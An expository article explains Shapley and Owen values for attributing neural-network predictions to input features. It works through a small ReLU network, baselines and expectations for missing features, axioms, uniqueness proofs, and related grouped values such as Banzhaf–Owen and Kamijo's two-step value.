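# Owen values for explaining neural networks, and the cost of computing them

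## Treating input features as players in a game

The Owen value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a jointly produced total among players who belong to groups, as members of a parliament belong to parties. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain a trained model's output for a particular input. The players are the model's input features (pixels of an image, words of a sentence, columns of a table), the total is the model's output, and each group contains related features, such as the pixels of one region or the words of one phrase.

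The mathematician Guillermo Owen published the Owen value in 1977. It extends the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for players without groups. The Owen value uses the same notion of a game, the same idea of averaging over orders and most of the same axioms, and it also takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. This section therefore starts with the Shapley value.

### Splitting one prediction

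Attributing a prediction means splitting it into one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. With nothing known about the passenger, the chance of survival is 32%, the overall survival rate. A simple statistical model that uses the passenger's features predicts 67%. The attribution explains the increase by showing that being a woman raised the chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

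An explanation of this kind is local, meaning that it applies to one input and not to the model's behaviour in general. It also describes the model rather than the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because doing so requires assumptions about how the data arose that people who publish attributions rarely state.

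The model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and outputs a single number $f(x)$, which for a classifier is the score of one class. This number means little by itself, so most attribution methods compare it with the output for a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents "no information", and divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the input features.

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ the division is easy. The difference is $\sum_i w_i (x_i - x'_i)$, and each term involves one feature only. Neural networks offer no such terms, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. A very small network already has the problem:

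$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 12 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_3 - 1\big)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The inner part, $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output is 12 at the input $(1,1,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0,0)$, so there are 12 units to divide among the three features.

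Resetting one feature at a time and measuring how far the output falls can miss features that matter, because two features can hide each other's contributions. Resetting feature 1 alone gives $f(0,1,1) = 12$, so the output doesn't fall, and the same is true of feature 2. Resetting feature 3 alone brings the output down to 0. By this test, feature 3 accounts for the whole output and features 1 and 2 for none of it. But resetting features 1 and 2 together also brings the output to 0, so the pair must matter.

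Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same point with the expression "1 OR 1". Either value alone determines the answer, so masking one value at a time makes both seem irrelevant. The two methods they knew of in 2010 for explaining arbitrary classifiers both worked this way. Their remedy was to look at what happens across all subsets of the features. This connects the problem to cooperative game theory, which studies sets in which every subset is assigned a number.

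### Coalitions, and what it means for a feature to be missing

Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the set of features. A coalition is any subset $S$ of $N$, read as the features that are present while the rest are missing. A value function, or game, is a rule $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ for every coalition. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change when it joins:

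$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares the set-up to a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. An employee's marginal contribution is the extra profit the company makes when that person joins the others who are there.

Machine learning models are not coalitional games, as Chen and colleagues point out in a heading. An employee can be absent, but a network with three inputs always needs three numbers, so someone has to choose values for the missing features. Three ways of choosing them dominate the literature. In the formulas below, $x_S$ stands for the values of the present features, and the subscript $N \setminus S$ marks the missing ones.

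The simplest is to fill the gaps from the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Evaluating each coalition then takes one run of the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average of the data, and, for an image, a blurred copy of it.

Instead of one reference input, one can use many and average. The marginal expectation draws the missing values from the data, paying no attention to the values of the present features:

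$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

where $X$ is a random input from the data. Some authors call this version interventional, since it amounts to overwriting inputs inside the computer. Chen and colleagues note a convenient fact about it: the attributions it leads to are the fixed-baseline attributions averaged over baselines drawn from the data.

The conditional expectation also averages over the data, but only over inputs that agree with what is already known:

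$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The conditional expectation is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. It is harder to compute than the marginal expectation because it requires estimating, for every coalition, how the missing features depend on the present ones. When the features are statistically independent, the present ones give no information about the missing ones, so the two expectations are equal.

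The three treatments can give very different values, as the small network shows. Suppose that half the records in the data are $(0,0,0)$ and half are $(1,1,1)$, and consider the coalition that contains only feature 3. With the baseline $(0,0,0)$, its value is $f(0,0,1) = 0$. Under the marginal expectation, the other two features are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, regardless of feature 3, so the value is 6. Under the conditional expectation, $x_3 = 1$ implies that the record is $(1,1,1)$, so the value is 12. Researchers disagree about which treatment gives the best explanation, and all three remain in use.

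With the baseline fixed, the network defines a game. A coalition is worth 12 if it contains feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2, so $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ are worth 12 and the other five coalitions are worth 0. Game theorists call a version of this the glove game, in which players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove, player 3 owns the only left-hand glove, and only a pair can be sold.

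### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of feature 1 in this game is 12 when it joins feature 3 alone and 0 in every other case. Some rule has to combine these numbers into one. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the marginal contributions of feature $i$ over all coalitions that lack it:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

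where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The factorials look arbitrary until one thinks of the features as arriving one by one in a random order. There are $n!$ orders, all equally likely. For exactly the members of $S$ to be there when $i$ arrives, they must come first, in any of $|S|!$ arrangements, then $i$, then the remaining $n - |S| - 1$ features in any arrangement. The weight is thus the probability that $i$ finds precisely the coalition $S$ on arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in these terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

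The same quantity can therefore be written as a plain average over orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big(v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big)$$

where $\pi$ runs through all orders of the features and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $\pi$. Both forms give identical numbers. The form over coalitions has fewer terms, though their number still doubles with every added feature. The form over orders is easier to picture and to sample from, and the Owen value differs from the Shapley value only in the orders it admits.

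Three features can be ordered in six ways, so the running example fits in a small table. Each row shows one order and what each feature adds when the features arrive in that order.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
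| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In each order, the feature that completes the first working pair gets the 12. This is feature 3 in the four orders where it comes second or third. In the other two, feature 3 comes first and the next feature gets the 12. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of $(2, 2, 8)$. The formula over coalitions gives the same result. For example, feature 1 makes a nonzero contribution only when it joins $\{3\}$, which has weight $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$, so its value is $12/6 = 2$.

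Resetting one feature at a time instead gives $(0, 0, 12)$, because it uses only coalitions with a single feature missing, where features 1 and 2 always substitute for each other. The average over orders also includes cases where one of them arrives before its substitute and changes the output.

The treatment of missing features matters as much as the averaging. For the same network and input as before, and the two-record data described above, the marginal expectation gives the Shapley values $(1, 1, 4)$ and the conditional expectation gives $(2, 2, 2)$. Both sum to 6 rather than 12 because these games start, with no features present, from the average output over the data, which is 6. The conditional version treats all three features alike because any one of them reveals the others in this data.

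### Four axioms and why they leave one solution

Many other averages would also give features 1 and 2 some credit. The usual argument for Shapley's average is that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, which are properties a fair division ought to have. The axioms are simplest to state when $v(\varnothing) = 0$, which we can always arrange by subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ from every value of $v$.

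- Efficiency: the features' values add up to the value of the full coalition, $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$. With a fixed baseline, this means that the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
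- Null player: a feature that never changes anything receives nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Additivity: the value for a sum of two games is the sum of the values, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Some texts list three axioms and others list four. Shapley listed three, which the article *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces. One of them requires that if players outside a coalition contribute nothing, the coalition's members share the whole total among themselves. This covers both the efficiency and null player axioms.

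Additivity is the least obvious requirement of a fair division, but it has a natural reading for models. If a model's output is the sum of two networks' outputs, its attributions should be the sum of theirs. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the slightly stronger property of linearity, arguing that an attribution forces a linear form onto the model anyway, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. In *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) give another reading of additivity, for games in which $v(S)$ measures how well a model fits some data using only the features in $S$. In these games, the values computed on two data sets should add up to the values on the pooled set.

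The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms starts with the simplest games. For a nonempty coalition $T$, let $u_T$ be the game that is worth 1 to every coalition containing all of $T$ and 0 to every other. Game theorists call it a unanimity game because a coalition is worth nothing until every member of $T$ has joined. In the game $c\,u_T$, where $c$ is any number, a feature outside $T$ never changes a coalition's worth, so it receives 0 by the null-player axiom. The features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts by symmetry. Those amounts sum to $c$ by efficiency, so each member of $T$ must receive $c/|T|$.

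Every other game is a sum of such pieces. Shapley proved, as Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018), in *Games with Identical Shapley Values*, recount, that the unanimity games form a basis of the space of games: any $v$ can be written as $\sum_T c_T u_T$ in exactly one way, with one coefficient $c_T$ for each of the $2^n - 1$ nonempty coalitions. Additivity then forces the answer for $v$:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

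where the sum runs over the coalitions $T$ that contain $i$. For the small network the decomposition is

$$v = 12\,u_{\{1,3\}} + 12\,u_{\{2,3\}} - 12\,u_{\{1,2,3\}}$$

The last term is needed because the other two add up to 24 when all three features are present. Features 1 and 2 each receive $12/2 - 12/3 = 2$, and feature 3 receives $12/2 + 12/2 - 12/3 = 8$.

The argument so far shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, but we still need to check that the average over orders satisfies them. In any single order, each contribution starts where the previous one stopped, so the contributions sum to $v(N)$, and averaging over orders preserves this sum. A null player adds nothing in any order, so its average is zero. Swapping two interchangeable features turns each order into another order with their contributions exchanged, so their averages are equal. Each marginal contribution in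 $v + w$ is the sum of the corresponding contributions in $v$ and $w$, so the averages also add.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko worked in the opposite direction. They started with the coefficients $c_T$, which they call interactions, and divided each one equally among the features involved, reasoning that the interaction would not exist if any of them were missing. They then proved that the result was the Shapley value. In their "1 OR 1" example, the expected output is 3/4 when neither value is known. Learning either value alone raises the expectation by 1/4, and the interaction between them is $-1/4$. Each value therefore gets $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$, and the two shares add up to the rise from 3/4 to 1.

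Each of the four axioms is needed. Without the null player axiom, a rule could give every feature $v(N)/n$, including useless ones. Without symmetry, one could fix a single order and credit each feature with what it adds in that order, which gives $(0, 0, 12)$ for the order 1, 2, 3. Resetting one feature at a time violates efficiency, since in "1 OR 1" it gives both features zero even though the expectation rose by 1/4. (Its scores sum to 12 in the small network only by coincidence.) Without additivity, one could share the total equally among all features that are not null players. That rule gives $(4, 4, 4)$ in the running example, and not everyone would find it unfair.

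The axioms give a unique solution for a given game, but they don't determine which value function should define the game. The vectors $(2,2,8)$, $(1,1,4)$ and $(2,2,2)$ are each the only solution for their own value function.

### How the idea reached machine learning

Shapley's 1953 paper dealt with abstract games. Early on, people used his value and related ones to share costs and profits and to measure power in voting bodies. Statisticians later used the Shapley value to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, refitting the regression for every subset of them. This measures how much each variable contributes to the fit over the whole data set, but it doesn't explain individual predictions.

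Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this framework to single predictions. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, credits their 2010 article as the first to propose explaining model predictions this way. In 2009 they had already examined all subsets of features, but they obtained $v(S)$ by retraining the classifier on only the features in $S$. The 2010 version keeps the trained model and averages its output over all possible values of the missing features, weighting each equally. It also uses randomly drawn feature orders to estimate the result instead of calculating it in full.

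The method became widespread under another name. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They observed that six existing explanation methods, among them the popular LIME and DeepLIFT, all approximate the model near an input by a sum of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

in which $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. They then asked for three properties. The sum must reproduce the model's output at the input being explained; a missing feature must receive zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same, its attribution must not shrink. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. The last property, which they call consistency, does the work that additivity does in Shapley's proof, and the theorem leans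 on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. It follows that a method of this additive form whose numbers are not Shapley values must break at least one of the three properties.

SHAP also made the treatment of missing features a practical question, but did not settle it. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation. To make it computable, they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal expectation. They offer a further approximation, assuming that the model is also linear, which gives a fixed baseline at the average input. Later authors again treated these as three distinct value functions, and two programs that both report "SHAP values" may be computing Shapley values for different games.

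### Two ideas with Owen's name

Guillermo Owen's name is attached to two separate ideas. The Owen value, from 1977, is for players in fixed groups. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the Shapley value applied in two stages, between the groups and within them. The multilinear extension, from *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972), involves no groups. It gives the expected value of $v$ when each feature is present independently with its own probability, and it provides another way to compute the ordinary Shapley value. The estimator called Owen sampling is based on the multilinear extension, so it estimates Shapley values, not Owen values. Owen and Winter (1992), in *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value*, combined the two ideas, but they had to modify the extension method to compute a value for grouped players.

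## The Owen value, for features that come in groups

Features 1 and 2 play the same role in the small network, because only the larger of the two affects the output. They might be two sensors that measure the same temperature. An analyst could put them in one group and feature 3 in another. The Owen value takes such a partition as input, along with the game $v$. Owen (1977) designed it in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions* for games in which some players are more likely than others to act together because of "personal or political affinities". Game theorists call the groups a priori unions because they exist before the payoff is divided.

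Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had already studied games with fixed groups in 1974 (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2010, *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*). In their version, each group plays by itself and shares out only what it can produce alone. In the small network, neither $\{1,2\}$ nor $\{3\}$ produces anything alone, so every feature would receive 0 and the 12 units would stay unexplained. Owen kept all the players in one game and changed only the orders in which they can arrive.

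### Orders that keep each group together

Let $\mathcal{B} = \{B_1, \dots, B_m\}$ be the partition into $m$ groups. Owen's definition discards every order in which an outsider arrives between two members of the same group. One can arrange the groups in $m!$ ways and the members of each group $B_k$ in $|B_k|!$ ways, so $m!\,|B_1|! \cdots |B_m|!$ orders remain. The Owen value is the average marginal contribution over these:

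$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{m!\,|B_1|! \cdots |B_m|!} \sum_{\pi} \big(v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big)$$

where $\pi$ runs through the orders that keep every group together and $P_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of features that come before $i$. With the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, four of the six orders survive.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
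|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The Owen values are $(3, 3, 6)$, while the Shapley values are $(2, 2, 8)$. In *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, Wiese (2010) finds Owen values of $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$ for the same glove game with a pair of gloves worth 1 instead of 12.

The discarded orders are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. In both, feature 3 comes between the two sensors and gets the 12. It therefore gets the 12 in two of the four remaining orders, down from four of the original six.

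The Owen value equals the Shapley value when all the features form a single group or when each feature is a group by itself, because in both cases every order keeps the groups together.

### The same average as a sum over coalitions

Take a feature $i$ in group $B_k$. When it arrives, the features already present are some complete groups and some members of its own group. Let $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$ be the set of group labels, $R$ the labels of the groups that have arrived, $Q(R)$ the set of all features in those groups, and $S$ the members of $B_k$ that came before $i$. Collecting the orders that lead to the same $R$ and $S$ gives

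$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(|B_k|-|S|-1)!}{|B_k|!} \,\big(v(Q(R) \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q(R) \cup S)\big)$$

Both fractions are Shapley weights. The fraction with $R$ is the probability that exactly the groups in $R$ come before group $k$ when the groups are ordered at random. The fraction with $S$ is the probability that, inside group $k$, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The order of the groups is independent of the order inside a group, so the two probabilities multiply. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition of all features that come before it.

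In the running example, feature 1 can join a coalition with or without feature 2, and with or without the other group. Each of the four combinations has weight $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. Feature 1 changes the output only when it joins $\{3\}$, where it adds 12, so its Owen value is $12/4 = 3$. The Shapley formula gives that coalition a weight of only 1/6.

Feature 3 joins either the empty coalition or the complete pair $\{1,2\}$, each with weight 1/2, so its Owen value is 6, compared with a Shapley value of 8. The Owen sum omits the coalitions $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ because each contains only half of a group. In the Shapley formula, each has weight 1/6 and feature 3 adds 12 to each, so omitting them removes 4. Raising the weight on $\{1,2\}$ from 1/3 to 1/2 adds back 2.

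### Dividing among the groups, then within each

The double sum also describes a division in two steps. For the step between groups, treat each whole group as one player. This is the quotient game:

$$v^{\mathcal{B}}(R) = v(Q(R)) \quad \text{for every } R \subseteq M$$

Each group's share is its Shapley value in the quotient game. The step inside a group needs a game of its own, one that assigns a number to every subset $T$ of $B_k$. Calvo and Gutiérrez describe how to build it. Let $T$ take the place of its whole group in the quotient game, and use the Shapley value that $T$ receives there:

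$$w_k(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(v(Q(R) \cup T) - v(Q(R))\big)$$

Feature $i$'s Shapley value in the game $w_k$ is its Owen value. The terms $v(Q(R))$ cancel in the difference $w_k(S \cup \{i\}) - w_k(S)$, and the weighted sum of these differences over all $S$ is the double sum.

The quotient property now takes one line. Shapley values add up to the worth of the full coalition, and the full coalition in the game $w_k$ is the group itself, so

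$$\sum_{i \in B_k} \mathrm{Ow}_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = w_k(B_k) = \phi_k(v^{\mathcal{B}})$$

A group's members together receive what the group would receive as a single player. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) credits a 1992 paper by Eyal Winter with verifying this.

In the running example, neither group produces anything without the other, so each group gets 6 of the 12 units in the quotient game. Inside the pair, $w(\{1\}) = w(\{2\}) = w(\{1,2\}) = 6$, so either sensor alone would receive as much as both together. Whichever sensor comes first adds 6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 3.

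When $T$ takes the group's place, the rest of the group is treated as missing. Calvo and Gutiérrez note that the final payoffs would be the same if the rest stayed in the game, either as separate players or as a new group, and refer to Hart and Kurz (1983), *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, for details.

*An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure* (Casajus, 2006) gets the same numbers another way. For each order of the groups, it splits what each group adds at its turn among the group's members using the Shapley value, then it averages the results over all the orders. If the pair arrives before feature 3, it adds nothing and both sensors get 0. If it arrives afterwards, either sensor alone can add the 12, so each gets 6. The average for each sensor is again 3.

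Because of the quotient property, a group's total depends only on the model's outputs when every group is either entirely present or missing. A game from Calvo and Gutiérrez shows how this differs from the Shapley value. Let $v(\{3\}) = 3$, $v(\{1,3\}) = 4$, $v(\{2,3\}) = 3$ and $v(\{1,2,3\}) = 3$, with every other coalition worth 0, and let features 1 and 2 form a group. When feature 3 is present, feature 1 can raise the output by 1 and feature 2 can cancel the rise, but adding both together never changes the output. Their Owen values are $1/4$ and $-1/4$, which sum to zero. Their Shapley values are $1/6$ and $-1/3$, which sum to $-1/6$ even though the pair has no joint effect.

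Some machine-learning work does only the step between groups. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) explain forecasts of electricity demand by computing exact Shapley values with groups of inputs as the players. One of the explainers they compare treats the demand on each of the past seven days as one group and every other variable, such as temperature, as another. Owen values for the same game would split a day's score among its hours without changing the day's total.

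Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score high either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. Splitting the score among the members does not always show which. For example, two features that add 12 only when both are present receive 6 each, and so do two features that add 6 each on their own.

### Owen's axioms

Owen showed that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value, with the partition held fixed when two games are added. Two new axioms replace Shapley's symmetry axiom:

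- Symmetry within groups: if two features in the same group add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither, they receive the same value.
- Symmetry between groups: if two groups add the same amount to every collection of other groups, the members of one receive the same total as the members of the other.

Shapley's symmetry axiom applies to any two interchangeable features, while Owen's version applies only to features in the same group. Owen also requires interchangeable groups to receive equal totals. The Shapley value fails this requirement in the running example, where the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ are interchangeable in the quotient game but have Shapley totals of 4 and 8.

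Wiese shows that for a game this simple, the axioms give the answer without any averaging. The two groups are interchangeable, so they receive equal totals, and by efficiency each total is 6. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable within their group, so they receive 3 each.

### Why only one value satisfies them

The general proof follows Shapley's and again starts from the unanimity games $c\,u_T$. Features outside $T$ receive 0 by the null player axiom. Let $m_T$ be the number of groups that contain a member of $T$. In the quotient game, a coalition is worth $c$ if it includes all $m_T$ of these groups and 0 otherwise, so the groups are interchangeable. By symmetry between groups and efficiency, each receives a total of $c/m_T$. The members of $T$ within each group are also interchangeable, so they share that total equally.

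Additivity extends this to every game $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{m_T\,|B(i) \cap T|}$$

where $B(i)$ is the group that contains $i$. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, state the value in this form. The Shapley value divides $c_T$ by the number of features in $T$. The Owen value divides it first by the number of groups involved and then by the number of features involved from $i$'s own group.

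At most one rule can therefore satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders that keep groups together satisfies them. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom hold for it as they do for Shapley's average. Both symmetry axioms hold because swapping two interchangeable features in the same group, or two whole groups, turns one permitted order into another. Shapley's full symmetry axiom fails because swapping two features from different groups can break the groups apart.

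The decomposition of the running example, $12\,u_{\{1,3\}} + 12\,u_{\{2,3\}} - 12\,u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, shows why the Shapley and Owen values differ. Each positive term involves two features from different groups, so both values split it into 6 and 6. The negative term corrects for the sensors duplicating each other. The Shapley value divides this deduction into three equal parts of 4. The Owen value deducts 6 from each group, and so 3 from each sensor and 6 from feature 3. Feature 3 therefore gets $6 + 6 - 6 = 6$ under the Owen value and $6 + 6 - 4 = 8$ under the Shapley value.

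### Doing without additivity

This proof relies mainly on additivity, which several game theorists dislike. Casajus finds it mathematically convenient but sees no fairness consideration in it. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya agree, and they replace additivity and the null player axiom with marginality, the condition that a player's value depends only on that player's marginal contributions. H. Peyton Young had done the same for the Shapley value in 1985. The Owen value is also the only value that satisfies marginality, efficiency and the two symmetry axioms.

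Their proof is by induction on the number of nonzero coefficients $c_T$. If there are none, the game is zero everywhere, and symmetry and efficiency give every feature 0. Otherwise, consider a feature that is missing from at least one of the sets $T$. Deleting the terms without that feature doesn't change its marginal contributions, so by marginality its value is the same in a game with fewer terms, where the result already holds. The features that belong to every $T$ are interchangeable, and so are their groups, so symmetry and efficiency determine their values. The null player axiom also follows, because a null player has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game and must therefore receive 0.

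He and colleagues name a dozen later axiomatizations, published between 1992 and 2024, and add three more. One of theirs keeps four of Owen's axioms and weakens symmetry between groups. The weaker axiom requires two groups to receive equal totals only if no feature of either group ever adds anything while some feature of the other is missing. The running example does not meet this condition, because feature 3 adds 12 to $\{2\}$ while feature 1 is missing. A further axiom, invariance across games, requires feature 3 to receive the same amount in the example as in the game $12\,u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, where the total is the same and neither group is worth anything alone. The weaker axiom applies to that game and gives feature 3 a value of 6, so feature 3 also receives 6 in the example.

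Because of these results, a reader who rejects additivity, one of Owen's axioms, can still derive the Owen value from other axioms, but every list of axioms depends on the partition.

### Whether feature 3 should lose credit

Game theorists usually justify the shift from 8 to 6 in terms of bargaining. Without groups, the owner of the only left-hand glove can make the two owners of right-hand gloves compete with each other. If those two form a cartel, they stop competing and get better terms. Hart and Kurz, whom Calvo and Gutiérrez quote, give the everyday example of someone who has to check a deal with a spouse first, so the other side has to convince two people.

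Features don't bargain, so an attribution needs a different defence, and redundant inputs provide a better one. If the network had a single temperature sensor, the sensor and feature 3 would each have a Shapley value of 6. A second sensor that does the same job raises feature 3's value to 8. With nine such sensors it would be 10.8, because feature 3 gets the 12 units in every ordering except those where it comes before all the sensors, and the sensors would share the remaining 1.2. The model depends on the temperature as much as before, but the temperature's total Shapley credit shrinks as more inputs record it. If the sensors form a group, their Owen values add up to 6 however many there are.

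On the other hand, feature 3 is the only feature whose removal alone brings the output to 0, and nothing in the network favors one partition over another. If the analyst had grouped feature 1 with feature 3 instead, the Owen values would be $(3, 0, 9)$. Feature 2 does exactly what feature 1 does, but it would get nothing because it could only arrive before both of the other features or after both. Grouping features 2 and 3 gives $(0, 3, 9)$.

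The average of $(3,3,6)$, $(3,0,9)$ and $(0,3,9)$ is $(2,2,8)$, the Shapley value. According to Wiese, Casajus proved in 2010 that Owen values always average to the Shapley value if one draws the partition at random in a way that ignores the players' labels. So the Shapley value is a reasonable answer for someone who has no idea which features belong together. An analyst who prefers $(3,3,6)$ should have a reason for the grouping that doesn't come from the axioms.

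Grouping also doesn't always favour the features inside the group. The table compares three games on the same three features, again with the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$.

| Coalitions worth 12 | Shapley value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 with at least one of 1 and 2 | (2, 2, 8) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Any two or more features | (4, 4, 4) | (6, 6, 0) |
| All three features only | (4, 4, 4) | (3, 3, 6) |

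When the output needs all three features, the pair counts as one of two indispensable groups, so each of its members receives less than it would if the two were not grouped. Wiese proves that in a game $u_T$, a member of $T$ that shares its group with other members of $T$ never loses by forming its own group. He compares this with the European Union, where the average German seems to have a smaller chance of becoming a commissioner than the average Irish person.

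When any two features suffice, the pair produces the whole output by itself, so feature 3 gets nothing. Casajus thinks this fits our intuitions about players who bargain as one person. It is harder to defend as an explanation of a model, because feature 3 changes the output by 12 whenever exactly one of the other features is present, and a reader who sees a zero could easily conclude that the model ignores feature 3.

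### Two related values and the axioms they give up

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives equal weight to every coalition a player can join. Owen extended it to groups in 1982. *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games* (Saavedra-Nieves, 2022) gives the formula for this Banzhaf–Owen value, which uses the same marginal contributions as the double sum above but replaces the factorial weights with $1/2^{m-1}$ for the groups and $1/2^{|B_k|-1}$ for the members.

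With two groups of at most two features, these weights equal Owen's, so the running example again gives $(3,3,6)$. The two rules give different values if the temperature group has a third sensor. The Owen values are then 2 for each sensor and 6 for feature 3. Under the Banzhaf–Owen rule, a sensor changes the output in only one of eight equally weighted coalitions, the one that contains feature 3 and no other sensor, so it receives $12/8 = 1.5$. Feature 3 still receives 6. The total is 10.5 instead of 12, which violates efficiency. The rule also violates symmetry between groups, because the two groups are interchangeable but receive 4.5 and 6. Calvo and Gutiérrez also list mixed rules that use the Banzhaf value at one level and the Shapley value at the other. Using the Shapley value within groups makes the totals of interchangeable groups equal again, but does not guarantee efficiency.

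The two-step Shapley value gives up the null player axiom instead. Its name is confusing, because the Owen value also applies Shapley's rule in two steps. Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, defines it for a feature $i$ in group $B_k$ as

$$\psi_i = \phi_i(v|_{B_k}) + \frac{\phi_k(v^{\mathcal{B}}) - v(B_k)}{|B_k|}$$

where $v|_{B_k}$ is the game restricted to coalitions inside the group. The members first divide what the group is worth alone by the Shapley value. They then share equally whatever the group gains from the presence of the others. Group totals are the same as under the Owen value, and in the running example so are the individual values.

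A game from Kamijo, scaled to 12 units, shows how the Owen value differs from the two-step Shapley value. The output is 12 if features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, and the groups are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Feature 3 never changes the output, so its Owen value is 0. The two-step Shapley value splits the second group's 6 units equally, so feature 3 receives 3. Kamijo intends this as mutual aid among group members, but in an attribution it credits an input that the model ignores.

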